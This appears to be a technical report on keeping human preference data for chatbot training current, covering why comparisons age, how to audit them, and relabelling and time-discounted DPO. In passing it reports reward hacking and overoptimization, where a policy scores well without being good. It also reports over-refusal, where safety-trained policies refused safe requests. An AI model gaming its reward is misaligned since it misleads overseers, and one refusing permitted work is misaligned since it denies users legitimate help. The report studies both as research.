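# Keeping Human Preference Data Current: Relabelling, Active Learning and the Cost of Feedback at Scale

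## What human comparison data are and why they go out of date

Human comparison data are records of which of two answers a person preferred. Developers use them to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, after the models have learned to predict text. Predicting text well does not make a model helpful, and nobody has written a formula for a helpful answer. But people can usually pick the better of two answers, and they find this much easier than writing a good one, as Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

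Each comparison consists of a prompt, two responses and a choice between them made by a rater, the person labelling the data. Raters follow a labelling standard, the written instructions that define what counts as the better response. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an early family of chat models, describes a large collection of these comparisons. Raters wrote a prompt, had to choose between responses from two variants of the model, and marked their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better. Meta gathered more than 1.4 million comparisons this way, in weekly batches. The choice is always relative, so a rater may have to pick the less wrong of two wrong responses.

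Here is an invented record, with the metadata that a developer should keep beside it.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Prompt | A tenant asks how to recover a deposit that the landlord has kept |
| Response A | Four steps, from a dated letter to a small-claims court |
| Response B | One sentence of advice to see a lawyer |
| Choice | A, slightly better |
| Date | 14 March 2026 |
| Source model | A: chat model version 7; B: chat model version 6 |
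| Labelling standard | Helpfulness guidelines, version 3.2 |
| Rater pool | Contract raters, UK, English; rater 0481 |

Training needs only the first four rows. A team in a hurry can easily leave out the other four, but someone will need them to work out two years later whether the comparison still holds. Real records often include some of these details and lack others. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models, and its released log gives the two models, the vote, a timestamp, a scrambled identifier for the voter, the language and length of the prompt, and several tags for difficulty. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) point out in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* that the log contains no prompt or answer text, so an analyst can trace how votes changed over time but cannot show the same two answers to a new rater.

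### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard way to use comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes in three steps. First, the developer trains the language model to imitate example answers. Next, the developer samples pairs of responses from that model, has raters compare them, and fits a second model, the reward model, which gives any response a score meant to predict human preference. Finally, the language model, now called the policy, writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy towards higher scores. A penalty for moving too far from the starting model keeps the policy's responses similar to those the raters saw.

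Raters supply choices and the reward model has to produce scores. The Bradley-Terry model links the two. It assumes that the chance of preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores, $r_A$ and $r_B$:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0, the formula gives a 73% chance that a rater prefers A. Scores of 7.0 and 6.0 give the same result, because only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%.

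Fitting the reward model means choosing scores that make the recorded choices as likely as possible. For each comparison the training loss is $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$. In the 73% example the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B, so a surprising label changes the scores more than an expected one. Even a good reward model often disagrees with raters, partly because many pairs are close. On Meta's helpfulness test, the helpfulness reward model for Llama 2 matched the rater's choice in 81% of pairs where the rater marked one response "significantly better", but in only 55% where the rater marked it "negligibly better" or was unsure.

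Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the separate reward model. A language model assigns a probability to every possible response, and DPO builds the score out of those probabilities. The score of response $y$ to prompt $x$ is

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen model from which training started, and $\beta$ is a constant that sets how strongly the policy is tied to that model. Putting these scores into the same Bradley-Terry loss raises the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones. In its basic form the policy writes nothing new during training and learns only from the stored pairs.

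Both methods therefore depend on which model generated the stored responses. In reinforcement learning, data are usually called on-policy if the most recent version of the policy produced them. Lambert explains that people who work with comparisons use the term more loosely, for responses from the current family of models. This report also uses the looser sense, and calls comparisons on-policy if the current policy or a closely related model generated the responses.

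### Four causes of ageing

Comparison data can lose much of their value within months. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports figures from Meta's chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. A reward model fitted to data up to September 2024 predicted 72.5% of raters' choices in the latest batch of that data. On the next three batches, the last of them from late December, its accuracy was between 56% and 58%, where guessing would give 50%. In a separate set, where raters chatted with the character live, accuracy fell from 61% to almost exactly chance.

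The own-batch figure is inflated if any of the test comparisons were also in the model's training data. Several things also changed between batches at once, so the drop cannot be attributed to any one of them. More encouragingly, the same table shows that a reward model trained on all the data up to late December scored 74.2% on the September batch, about as well as the September model had. The old labels apparently did not conflict with the new ones but were no longer enough on their own.

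Comparison data age when the policy changes or users bring new requests. The stored labels generally remain correct, but they apply to fewer of the cases that now matter. If the labelling standard or people's own judgements change, the labels themselves may become wrong.

Training alone changes the policy's responses. Each update moves the policy further from the model that generated the stored pairs, so the reward model has to score answers less and less like those it was fitted to. Ackermann and colleagues describe the resulting overoptimization, in which scores keep rising while quality, as people judge it, stalls or falls. They argue that even an unlimited supply of the old comparisons would not fix this, because no reward model matches human preference everywhere, and one fitted to the old responses is accurate on those but not necessarily on the new ones. In a small simulation where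 they knew the true reward, the reward model's accuracy dropped quickly as the policy moved, and the true reward improved at first and then began to fall.

Meta had a similar problem with version 12 of its characters. A reward model trained on user traffic scored the new version above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, which was above the usual range of 50% to 65%. A reward model trained on internal conversations did so 43.7% of the time. In the live test, depth of engagement was 2.9% lower. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had led the policy to produce responses that the reward model could not score reliably.

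DPO has the same problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, points out that styles, lengths or loopholes that were rare in the comparisons can force either method to extrapolate. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that the performance of DPO-style methods varies with the gap between the model in training and the stored responses. Small gaps may be riskier than large ones. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023), reward models were overconfident on responses slightly unlike their training data but well calibrated on very different ones. A policy that drifts gradually spends a lot of its time in the range where the reward model is overconfident.

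Users also change what they ask for. Writing fell from 36% to 24% of ChatGPT messages in about a year, while requests for information rose from 14% to 24%, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) shows a similar shift in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Writing and technical help dominated early use there, and in Brazil writing briefly passed 40% of conversations. By 2025, practical guidance and information had overtaken them.

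Newcomers with different needs could explain some of this, but individuals change too. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) tracked the same participants over time and found that they brought a wider range of topics, including more sensitive ones such as health and mental health. Anthropic (2026) found that people spread their use of Claude.ai, its chat service, over more tasks between November 2025 and February 2026. The Decoder reported that the ten most common tasks fell from 24% of traffic to 19% over that period. A dataset built when a third of requests were for drafting and editing may contain thousands of comparisons between cover letters and very few between answers about a new medication. The cover-letter labels are still right, but they give the reward model little help in scoring answers about the medication.

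Changes to the labelling standard are the one cause of outdated comparisons that developers control. In versions 11 and 12 of Meta's characters, emoji use rose until responses began to look formulaic and inauthentic. For versions 13 to 15, Meta changed both the guidelines for raters and the mix of training data, and emoji use came back down. A rater who reasonably chose the response with more emoji under the old guidelines might well choose the other response under the new ones. Safety guidelines also change, and Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) warn in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* that safety data can become outdated as a result.

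The standard raters apply can reverse a label. Meta gave Llama 2's raters separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety because a response with detailed bomb-making instructions could count as helpful and still be unsafe. A developer who pools comparisons without recording which guidelines applied will find contradictions in the data and may mistake them for careless rating.

People's judgements are the hardest of the four to measure. Chen and colleagues examined 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on models with fixed versions. Voters could pick a winner, call a tie or say that both answers were bad. Across fourteen pairs of models with enough votes in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, and it rose for every pair. Individual voters became harsher over time, so turnover among voters cannot fully explain the rise, which also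 persisted after controlling for the kind of prompt.

Yet among voters who did pick a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024, with an uncertainty of about 2 percentage points either way over the seven months. It had dipped in 2023, when there were few votes. People seem to have become stricter about what counts as an acceptable answer without changing their minds about which answer was better. If so, comparisons may stay current better than absolute ratings stored with them, such as a thumbs-up. The evidence is not conclusive, because voters kept bringing new prompts and an average over many pairs of models can hide shifts that cancel out.

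Individual choices are less steady than that average. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the pairs across three to five sessions within about two weeks. Participants changed their answer to the same pair between 6% and 20% of the time on average, more often when the pair involved many trade-offs. For the least consistent group, models fitted to one session's choices generally became less accurate as later choices came in. Some participants may have changed their view after more thought, while others may just have been tired, and we can't tell which from the choices alone. Lay judgements about kidneys over a few days are also a poor guide to how fast opinions about chatbot answers change over years. Ordinary training makes no allowance for drift. *Controllable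 AI* (2026) reports work in which standard DPO, which treats preferences as fixed, performed worse when preferences drifted.

### Three decisions

Each of these causes needs a different remedy, but they can look identical at first, when all a developer sees is a reward model that agrees with raters less often than it used to. The developer can tell them apart using the date, source model, labelling standard version and rater pool of each comparison.

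The developer then has to decide which stored comparisons to keep as they are and which to change or discard. The developer also has to choose what to label next, because a policy can produce far more pairs of responses than people could ever judge. One way to choose is active learning, in which a model selects the examples that go to raters. Finally, the developer has to decide how much human labour to buy, since an AI judge, a language model used in place of a human rater, can supply at least some of the labels. Common practice offers little guidance on this because, according to Lambert, the balance between human and AI labels behind the latest models is unknown.

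## Testing whether a dataset is out of date

The cheapest check on a dataset is to compare its prompts with recent ones, because this needs no raters. Scoring the reward model on fresh comparisons takes some new labels, and relabelling a sample of old comparisons takes more. A developer who relabels also has to show raters some recent comparisons twice, to measure how often they contradict themselves when nothing has changed. Without that rate, the developer cannot tell whether differences between the old and new labels reflect a real change.

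### Have the prompts changed?

The developer draws one random sample of stored prompts and another of recent prompts, sorts both into the same topics and compares the shares. The same classifier has to sort both samples with the same instructions, or a change of classifier will look like a change in users. Chen and colleagues explain that Chatbot Arena's operators tagged prompts for difficulty after collecting them, using one language model and the same written criteria for every prompt, so a tag means the same on a 2023 prompt as on a 2024 prompt. With a thousand prompts from each period, the developer can measure a topic with a 10% share to within about 2 percentage points.

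The same check applies to language and length. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique of Chatbot Arena, tracks the languages of its prompts from April 2023 to January 2025. English fell from over 80% to nearly 50%, while Russian rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. Chinese reached 16.4% in March 2024, when Arena introduced a Chinese leaderboard, but had fallen back to 6.2% by January 2025. A developer who had rebuilt a dataset to match the March figures would have paid for a brief surge, so it is safer to look at several months of recent use than at one.

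Of the December 2024 prompts that the same researchers examined, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, or 9% counting near-copies.

A change in topics does harm only if the better answer depends on the topic. *The Leaderboard Illusion* illustrates this with a simulation of four invented models and two types of task. One model beat another 90% of the time on the first type and 20% of the time on the second. When the mix shifted towards the second type and one model dropped out halfway, the final ranking was completely different from the ranking when all four models stayed throughout. Each old result was correct when it was recorded, but together they gave the wrong order. The researchers chose the win rates by hand, so the simulation doesn't show how large the effect is in practice.

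### Does the reward model still predict raters' choices?

For the next check, the developer collects new comparisons between the current policy's responses to recent prompts. The developer then tests how accurately the reward model predicts the choices in these comparisons and in older ones, which are grouped by date and kept out of training. The new responses have to come from the current policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that some reward models were accurate on stored responses from a public dataset but inaccurate on the policy's own responses. These models trained the policy poorly and tended to cause reward hacking, in which the policy finds responses that score well without being good.

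Accuracy can also fall because the test got harder. The same reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2, a public test with much harder examples, than on the original RewardBench, according to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025). Real votes may be getting harder to predict too. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) reports that using a prompt's broad category to predict votes between five leading models in Arena's 2025 data was barely better than guessing. This is possibly because the models had become so evenly matched. A reward model should do better because it reads the full answers, but its accuracy will still drop as the answers get closer in quality, even if nobody's preferences have changed.

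One way to allow for this is to have several raters judge the same fresh comparisons. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. The paper treats this as a practical ceiling for a model trained on the labels, and its own model reached 65.7%. A model can exceed this ceiling, though. If 80% of raters prefer answer A, two random raters agree only 68% of the time, but a model that always picks A matches 80% of them.

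A better control is to train a second reward model in the same way but with recent comparisons included, then test both models on the same fresh data. This keeps the difficulty of the test pairs the same for both models, so the difference in their scores shows how much the recent data add.

These tests need more comparisons than developers might expect. *DualEval* (2026) reports the accuracy of two reward models on human votes from Arena, using between 120 and 376 pairs per topic. The public reward model was right on 57% of 195 coding pairs and 71% of 120 maths pairs, with margins of error of about 7 and 8 points. Samples this small can reveal a large gap between topics but will usually miss a 5-point fall over time. A developer needs about 1,400 comparisons from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 65%.

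### How fast do reward models age?

There is little direct evidence for chatbots. Meta's accuracy figures, which fell from 72.5% to below 60% within months, come from a single company and reflect several causes. Arena's public data would allow a cleaner test. Two releases, covering June to August 2024 and April to July 2025, include the text of prompts and responses, so a researcher could train a reward model on the first and test it on the second. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) pooled the two releases and split 128,317 comparisons at random. This suited their study of how much users gain from being matched to different models, but it put old and new votes on both sides of the split. They warn that such data become outdated very quickly because newer models are much better, but they did not measure how quickly.

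The best-designed test of whether preference data goes out of date used other kinds of preference. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to predict how people received various texts. They then retrained each model on only the earlier years of data and tested both versions on the same later texts. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen successful text above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

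| What the model predicted | Early version trained up to | AUC lost on later texts | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the press picked up a press release | 2021 | 0.066 | 0.005 to 0.106 |
| Upvotes for jokes | 2018 | 0.042 | 0.020 to 0.057 |
| Whether a conference accepted a paper | 2024 | 0.011 | −0.007 to 0.030 |
| Whether a paper won a spotlight or talk | 2024 | 0.009 | −0.041 to 0.060 |
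| Which BBC articles were most read | 2022 | 0.007 | −0.001 to 0.015 |

Only the predictors for press releases and jokes clearly got worse with age, and part of that decline may come from having fewer training examples (1,550 instead of 1,969 for press releases). *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) also found little decline, though it compared two periods of 2025 that were only months apart. It tested two models trained on preferences between scientific papers. The smaller model's accuracy was 80.9% and 80.4% in the two periods, and the larger model's was 83.4% and 81.4%.

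In all of these cases, people wrote press releases, jokes and papers without trying to influence the predictor's output. A policy in RLHF is trained against its reward model, so the reward model can go out of date much faster. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which an image generation system was trained against a frozen copy of its own judgement. The rank correlation between that judgement and an external panel's fell from 0.76 to 0.18 in one training run. Updating the judge on new images didn't solve the problem, because the judge had labelled those images itself. Agreement peaked at 0.50 after the first update and at only 0.19 after the fourth. This suggests that developers should test a reward model after every long training run as well as on a calendar schedule, although the study didn't use human comparisons of chatbot answers.

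### Are the old labels still right?

A reward model can fail on new data even when every old label is still correct, so the developer tests the labels separately by asking raters to judge the stored prompts and responses again, without showing them the original choices.

The sample to relabel should be random, because the comparisons that raters originally disagreed about change most on a second look, even if the dataset is not out of date. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored 250 texts a second time, and their scores moved furthest on the texts where they had differed most. Their scores also moved a little on texts where they had agreed. A developer who relabels only contested comparisons will find many changes and may mistake them for signs that the dataset is out of date.

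Repeating recent comparisons shows how much change to expect from inconsistency alone. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports one of the few such measurements for chatbot answers. Ten people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, then judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 cases (68%). The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". With so few cases, the true overall rate could be anywhere from the high 50s to the high 70s, and the difference between strong and slight preferences could be chance. Still, about a third of the choices changed within three days. A developer who found the same rate of change in two-year-old comparisons might discard the whole set, even though the labels were no less reliable than in their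 first week.

Raters who repeat a comparison shouldn't be able to answer from memory. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), the researchers waited a substantial time before repeating comparisons and swapped the order of the two responses. Without the swap, a rater who always favoured the left-hand response would look perfectly consistent. The researchers also included pairs of identical responses to catch raters who weren't reading.

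Relabelling can miss one way that a dataset goes out of date, which *StalePO* (2026) describes for machine translation. Translators correct the output of an old system, and developers store the corrected version as the preferred one. A newer system may then produce translations that are better than the stored ones in most respects and worse in a few. Raters who see only the stored pair will confirm the old choice, so the developer won't discover the problem. Developers could detect it by adding a response from the current policy to some of the relabelling tasks. If raters nearly always prefer the new response to the stored winner, the old label is still correct, but training on it would do little to improve the current policy.

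### An example audit

Suppose a developer relabels 400 comparisons from two years ago and 21% of the choices change. The developer also repeats 400 recent comparisons within a fortnight, and 12% of those change. The excess is 9 points, with a 95% interval of

$$0.09 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.21 \times 0.79}{400} + \frac{0.12 \times 0.88}{400}} = 0.09 \pm 0.051$$

or about 4 to 14 points. The old labels do seem to have aged, though most of the changes would have happened anyway.

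The share of comparisons on which preferences truly reversed is a little higher than 9%, because inconsistent answers can also hide reversals. If $n$ is the rate of inconsistent answers and $c$ is the share of true reversals, the developer will see a changed answer in $n + c(1 - 2n)$ of comparisons. With $n = 0.12$ and an observed rate of 0.21, $c$ is about 12%. This assumes that reversals are equally common on easy and hard pairs. If they fall mostly on hard pairs, where raters are less consistent, the true share is higher still.

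With only 100 comparisons in each sample, the same rates would give an interval from −1 to 19 points, which includes zero and so doesn't establish an excess. With 400 in each, a developer would still miss a true excess of 5 points about half the time. A developer who wants separate answers for four topics needs 400 comparisons in each topic, because splitting the original sample would leave only 100 per topic.

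The formula also assumes that judgements are independent, but judgements by the same rater or from the same week tend to be correlated. In Chen and colleagues' analysis of Arena votes, allowing for shocks shared within a week raised the standard error of the main trend from 0.07 to 0.18. Spreading an audit over several weeks and many raters reduces this problem.

The 9-point gap between the old and recent samples is evidence of ageing only if the two samples are equally difficult to judge. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports that 41% of slight preferences and 26% of strong ones changed within days. At those rates, if slight preferences made up 80% of the old sample and 20% of the recent one, the old sample would show 9 points more change even without ageing. The developer can prevent this by matching the samples on topic and on how strongly the original rater preferred the chosen response.

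The raters also have to be comparable. People agree with their own earlier labels more than with other people's. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), a study of people labelling social influence techniques, agreement was 0.44 with their own earlier labels and about 0.32 with each other, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A single new annotator can distort a result. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), exact agreement fell from 62% to 39% in a labelling round that a new annotator joined. The newcomer found stigma in 67% of items, compared with 30% and 25% for the two returning annotators.

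If new raters relabel the old comparisons while the original raters repeat their own recent ones, the audit will show more disagreement on the old comparisons even if their labels aren't out of date, because only the old rate includes disagreement between people. When the original raters have left, new raters should relabel both samples so that both rates include it. This still cannot separate the effect of age from a difference between the old and recent rater pools, so it is worth getting back even a few of the original raters.

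Finally, the developer can relabel half of the old sample under the original labelling standard and half under the current one. Splitting the sample raises the margin of error for each half to about 6.5 points, but it lets the developer tell a change in the rules from a change in people.

| What the developer finds | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Topics have shifted, and the reward model does worst on topics with few stored comparisons | Users bring new requests |
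| The reward model does well on old responses and badly on the current policy's, for the same kinds of prompt | The policy has changed |
| Old labels change under the current standard but hold under the old one | The labelling standard has changed |
| Old labels change under both standards, and more often than recent repeats do | People's judgements or the rater pool have changed |

After the audit, the developer can keep the relabelled comparisons as a fixed reference set and add some to each month's work. Chen and colleagues tested a version of this for absolute verdicts. For each model, they estimated each month's rise in "both are bad" votes from other models' pairs and subtracted it from the votes on that model's pairs. This reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. They suggest fixed prompts and answers would be a stricter reference than the fixed models they had to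 use.

### Changed values or noise?

Noise in ratings can look like a change in preferences. Ji and Chen (2025) argue in *Pref-GUIDE* that people who score a game-playing agent shift their standards within minutes. Their evidence is that the same person gave similar behaviour very different scores. Careless scoring would produce the same pattern, and they did not show raters the same behaviour twice to tell the two apart.

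The kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, published in November 2025, had 1,410 participants. Of these, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions, and 132 completed all five. Sessions were about 45 hours apart. In each one, participants made 60 choices between patients who differed in up to eight ways, such as years on the waiting list, expected years of life gained and past violent crimes. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the order of the patients and their features shuffled so that participants wouldn't recognise the repeats.

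The reported rate of changed answers, 6% to 20% depending on the pair, is how often people departed from their own most common answer. An audit like the one above gives a higher rate because it counts how often two answers differ. Someone who departs from their usual answer 20% of the time will give two different answers about 32% of the time, and for 6% the figure is about 11%. On that measure, the hardest kidney pairs were about as unstable as the chatbot answers in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*.

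Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session and checked whether the models from different sessions agreed. Agreement declined slightly as the gap between sessions grew. They then divided participants by how consistent their answers were and how stable their models were. The 147 people who were steady on both measures tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. The 153 who were unsteady on both kept using many features and changed how much weight they gave them.

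People whose choices were unstable were harder to predict. Neural networks trained on one person's choices had an error rate 16 points higher for the unsteady group than for the steady one. The gap was 5 points for a version of GPT-2, an early language model, trained on everyone's choices. Much of the gap has nothing to do with ageing, since no model can reliably predict someone who answers the same question in different ways. Better evidence of ageing is that models trained on one session from the unsteady group became less accurate at predicting later choices. The rise in error was significant for three of the four training sessions and narrowly missed significance for the other. But error would also rise if people grew more tired and careless.

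Keswani and colleagues want AI systems to follow "legitimate" changes in preference, such as a new view reached after reflection, and to ignore changes caused by fatigue or wandering attention. Both kinds of change can look the same in the data. A participant who considers fewer features by the fifth session may have worked out what matters, in which case the system should follow the later choices, or may be saving effort, in which case the earlier choices are better. The unsteady group may not have settled views yet, which would be a reason to ask them more questions before training on any of their answers. The researchers leave open whether a system should follow the earlier preference, the later one, an average or neither, because the answer depends on why the person changed. Giving recent labels more weight makes sense if values have changed, while training methods that tolerate wrong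 labels make sense if the changes are noise.

The study's percentages shouldn't be applied to chatbot data. The study was short, lasting only about eight days even for people who completed all five sessions. Participants also decided from a short list of facts, while chatbot raters read long answers and may have to check whether they are true. Those who kept coming back and passed every attention check were probably more careful than the average contract rater.

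The kidney study's design applies to chatbots much better than its numbers do. Chatbot developers can repeat comparisons within and across sessions, include easy and hard pairs, and track individual raters. They can also collect raters' reasons, which the kidney study mostly lacked. When a rater's second choice differs from the first, developers can show the rater both choices and ask which one they stand by and why.

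## Relabelling, down-weighting or dropping old comparisons

A developer can relabel old comparisons, give them less weight in training, or drop them. Relabelling replaces the recorded choice but keeps the old prompt and responses. It can correct labels made under an outdated standard, but it can't give a reward model examples of requests or answers that the dataset lacks.

| What has happened | Repair | What can go wrong |
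|---|---|---|
| The labelling standard has changed | Relabel the comparisons that the change affects | Both stored responses may be bad under the new standard |
| People's judgements have changed | Relabel if the changes fall in a few topics, down-weight by age if they are widespread | Old labels that are still right lose weight too |
| The policy has changed | Collect comparisons between its current responses, and meanwhile give more weight to old comparisons that resemble them | Few stored responses may resemble them |
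| Users bring new requests | Collect comparisons on the new requests, and adjust the weight of each topic | Weights cannot help a topic with no stored comparisons |
| Raters are inconsistent, but nothing has changed | Collect more labels for each comparison | The developer may mistake noise for ageing and discard good data |

A developer can reweight comparisons by topic, dividing each topic's current share of requests by its share of the dataset. If writing makes up 36% of the stored prompts but 24% of current ones, each writing comparison gets a weight of 0.67. If requests for information have risen from 14% to 24%, each of those comparisons gets a weight of 1.7. This corrects the balance between topics, but it assumes that requests within each topic have changed little.

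### Relabelling after a rule change

When OpenAI was collecting safety data, some raters who ranked responses to requests about self-harm favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries. Mu and colleagues cite this as an example of raters falling back on their own assumptions when instructions are too vague. They add that fixing such problems often means relabelling or collecting new data, which is slow and expensive.

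To relabel old comparisons, a developer first has to write the new rule. Raters cannot apply a rule such as "Prefer the response that directs the user to help available where they live" without knowing the user's country, which the stored record may not include. The rule therefore also has to cover unknown locations, perhaps by favouring a response that asks where the user is.

The developer then looks for the affected records. Suppose the dataset has 3,000 comparisons about self-harm. A text search finds that 700 have a US hotline number in only one of the two responses, and another 200 have one in both. The new rule is most likely to reverse labels among the 700. The search will miss responses that name the hotline without giving its number, so the developer also reads a random 300 of the remaining 2,100. If the rule affects none of those 300, it probably affects fewer than 1% of the rest.

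Before relabelling all 700, a few raters try the draft rule on the same 50 comparisons and discuss where they differ. Even a simple instruction can take several attempts to get right. Mu and colleagues describe auditing raters' labels every week to find gaps in the instructions. They had asked raters to collect "diverse" responses, and later had to define the word and give concrete examples.

Raters then judge the 700 comparisons without seeing the old choices. The developer mixes in some comparisons that the new rule doesn't affect. If 60% of the affected labels change and only 12% of the unaffected ones do, the rule accounts for most of the changes in the affected labels. Some comparisons should go to two raters. If the two agree less often than raters did under the old rule, the new rule is probably unclear, and rewriting it will help more than buying extra labels.

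Developers should store the new label beside the old one, each with its date, rater and version of the labelling standard. A developer who overwrites the old labels can't undo a bad rule change or measure its effect later. Training then uses the new labels for the affected comparisons and the old labels for the rest.

That leaves the 200 comparisons in which both responses give the US number. Raters can still choose between them, but neither is much use to someone in India, and the reward model learns nothing about what a useful response looks like. The developer should drop these comparisons or replace one of the responses.

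Mu and colleagues used replacement to correct a policy that refused too often. Their first policy trained on human safety data refused every safe request in their test set. Only a third of the comparisons on safe requests included a refusal marked bad, so the data contained three times as many refusals marked good as marked bad. This imbalance was enough to cause the problem even though safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training set. For every safe request, the researchers replaced one of the weaker responses with a refusal from a hand-compiled list of about 50. The next policy refused less often, but in a human evaluation it still refused about 15% of safe requests, compared with 2% for a policy trained without safety data.

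In their experiments, a policy trained with outdated safety data also refused too many safe requests. The researchers partly corrected this with rule-based rewards, which score responses against written rules.

### Down-weighting by age

Relabelling is practical when the developer can tell which comparisons a change affects. If people's judgements have drifted across many topics, nobody knows which labels are wrong, and relabelling everything may cost too much. A cheaper option is to count old comparisons less. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, adapt DPO to do this and call the result non-stationary DPO, or NS-DPO. It minimizes

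$$-\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\,\log \sigma\big(r_{\text{chosen},i}-r_{\text{rejected},i}\big)$$

where the scores $r$ are the usual DPO scores, $T$ is the present, and $t_i$ is the time step in which a rater made choice $i$. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Comparisons from the latest time step have a weight of 1, and the weight shrinks by a factor of $\gamma$ with each step further back. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO.

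Suppose a developer has 12 monthly batches of 1,000 comparisons and sets $\gamma$ to 0.9 a month. A comparison in the oldest batch then counts $0.9^{11}$, or 0.31. Unequal weights make the fitted scores less precise, as if the dataset were smaller. The effective sample size measures how much smaller:

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} \approx \frac{7{,}176^2}{4{,}843} \approx 10{,}600$$

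The discount therefore reduces precision about as much as losing 1,400 of the 12,000 comparisons would. A factor of 0.5 would cut the effective sample to about 3,000 comparisons.

A mild discount on old comparisons has little downside, but it doesn't correct much for a sudden change in the labelling standard. If the standard changed just before the latest batch, the discount raises that batch's share of the total weight only from 8% to 14%, and labels made under the old standard still carry the other 86%. A developer who knows when the standard changed should relabel or drop the affected comparisons instead.

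NS-DPO can be used without knowing when or how preferences changed. It assumes a limit, $B_T$, on the total change, summed across time steps. Within this limit, preferences can reverse suddenly or drift slowly. The method also assumes that the mix of prompts stays the same, so it addresses changed judgements but not new requests.

Son and colleagues prove a guarantee for a simplified policy that scores responses using a weighted sum of $d$ fixed features. With $n$ comparisons spread over time, the policy's expected reward falls short of the best possible by at most an amount of order

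$$d\,B_T^{1/2}\,n^{-1/4}$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving this bound takes 16 times as many comparisons. When preferences are fixed, standard methods have bounds that halve with 4 times as many. The bound also shrinks only if preferences settle down. If they keep drifting at a steady pace, $B_T$ grows as fast as the dataset and the bound gets worse. The value of $\gamma$ used in the proof depends on $B_T$ too, and a developer has no direct way to measure that.

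The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and simulated preference drift. In one, Son and colleagues gradually shifted the preferred answers to survey questions about global issues from those common in the US to those common in Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO predicted the final preferences more than 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for standard DPO. Adding the date to each prompt, so that the model could learn the change, hardly helped.

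In other experiments, one reward model supplied the labels up to a certain time step and another supplied them afterwards. NS-DPO led by as much as 20 points when the switch came late and reversed most of the labels, because it gives newer labels more weight. If the switch comes after 80 of 100 time steps, for example, the new labels make up 20% of the data but carry 65% of the weight when $\gamma$ is 0.95.

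On one of the two datasets, however, NS-DPO did no better than DPO when the switch reversed 70% of the labels or fewer. In the previous section's example audit, about 12% of preferences had reversed. Down-weighting the whole dataset would probably help little for a developer with a similar result. On the other dataset, NS-DPO did better than DPO at 70% when the switch came late, but the researchers had calculated $\gamma$ from the date of the switch.

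When preferences were stable, down-weighting old comparisons with NS-DPO performed as well as standard DPO. In a small simulation, dropping old comparisons and training on only the most recent third or half of the time steps eventually reached about the same accuracy as NS-DPO. The simulation suited dropping, because preferences had finished changing by the last third of the period.

A developer can choose $\gamma$ by holding back the latest batch, training with several values including 1, and checking which version best predicts the held-back choices. With a batch of 1,000, differences of one or two percentage points will be mostly chance, so it makes sense to pick the mildest discount that does about as well as the best.

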